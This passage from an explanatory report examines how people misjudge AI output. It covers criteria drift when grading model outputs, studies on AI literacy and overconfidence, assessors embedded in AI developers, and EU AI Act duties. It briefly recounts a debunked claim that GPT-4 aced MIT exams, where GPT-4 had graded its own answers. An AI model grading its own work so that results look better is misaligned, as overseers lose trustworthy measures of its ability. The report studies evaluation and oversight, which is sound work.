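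Grading also exposed disagreements that a written criterion had hidden. Everyone wanted outputs without hashtags, but one participant wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same check, which looked only for the hashtag character and so would pass "Nike" even for the participant who wanted it left out.

A team can allow for criteria drift and still fix its scoring in advance if it works out its criteria on a first batch of outputs, then fixes them before scoring a fresh batch. One participant suggested reading at least 20 outputs first. If a new kind of failure turns up later, the team should change the criteria openly and regrade everything, including the outputs of any model it is comparing. Otherwise it can't tell whether the model improved or the criteria became easier to meet. Changing "all" to "most" may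 have been a sensible correction, but it also made the model look better.

The study involved nine people and one supplied task, so it can't show how common criteria drift is. It does show that people still need to look at the outputs when grading is automatic. Shankar and colleagues also describe a claim by MIT researchers that GPT-4 could ace the university's exams in electrical engineering and computer science. Critics debunked it within hours, partly because GPT-4 had graded its own answers.

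### Training and AI literacy

Knowing more about AI doesn't reliably improve people's judgement, though employers often respond to mistaken beliefs about AI with training. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people solved 20 logic problems from a law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. On average, they got 13.0 right and thought they had got 16.5. The higher people rated their technical understanding of AI, the more they overestimated their results.

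That link is weak, since the correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation. Participants received no training and rated their own knowledge. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Assess AI Literacy* that such self-ratings don't match objective tests well. The AI also may not have caused the overestimation. In a second study, which offered a bonus for accurate estimates, people with ChatGPT overestimated their score by 3.8 points and people without it by 3.9.

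In the first study, participants' estimates of ChatGPT became less accurate after they used it on 20 problems without learning which answers were correct. Beforehand, they guessed that ChatGPT alone would solve 16.5 of the problems, and afterwards they guessed 17.7. Its actual average was 13.7. Judging by the spread of the answers, some people must have entered impossible numbers above 20, but the estimate rose just as much among the 59 people who got exactly 14 problems right, whose answers were far less scattered.

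In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, researcher Robin Welsch suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people use AI well. Other findings fit this. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a model in training scored higher on an AI literacy scale than a control group, but about the same on the item about recognizing persuasion by AI (5.53 against 5.42, p = 0.381). The review *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) reports that people with moderate AI literacy tend to trust AI most appropriately, while very heavy users may rely on it too much.

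Practical training looks more promising. According to *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) proposes that students repeatedly use tests and documentation to check outputs that are correct, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, or correct for the wrong reason. The proposal is untested, but it would give students the feedback that the ChatGPT users lacked. An employer could do something similar by having new staff predict the results of the company's own tests.

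### Assessors inside AI companies

Outsiders have usually had to judge claims about the most powerful models from what the developer chose to show them. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees now had access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions in their reports but can't block the reports, whereas it had a veto over METR's review of its February Risk Report. In mid-November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

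Placing assessors inside a company targets selective exposure. They can see failures that never appear in a system card, and can ask to hear from employees whose answers the company had no reason to question. But assessors may come to share the staff's mistaken impressions, and the agreements are too new for anyone to know whether assessors' judgements are more accurate. Scoring their written predictions after each release would provide evidence.

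### What EU law requires

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, on AI literacy, is one of two places where the Act addresses mistaken beliefs. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on July 27, 2026. According to *AI literacy*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, companies that provide or use AI systems must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate the systems for them. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes this as a relaxation of the original duty. A company could therefore comply by offering a course that doesn't make its employees' expectations any more accurate.

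The other provision is Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, including software for screening job applicants. It requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an AI system's output (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). The article does not apply yet. Its amended start dates are December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and August 2, 2028, for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*).

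The experiments with warnings suggest that a duty to make people aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself. Kim and colleagues found in their experiment that hedged answers did more, but they still advise regulators against requiring such wording everywhere, because its effect depends on the phrase and the setting. They recommend that companies run user tests of any measure meant to reduce overreliance before releasing it.
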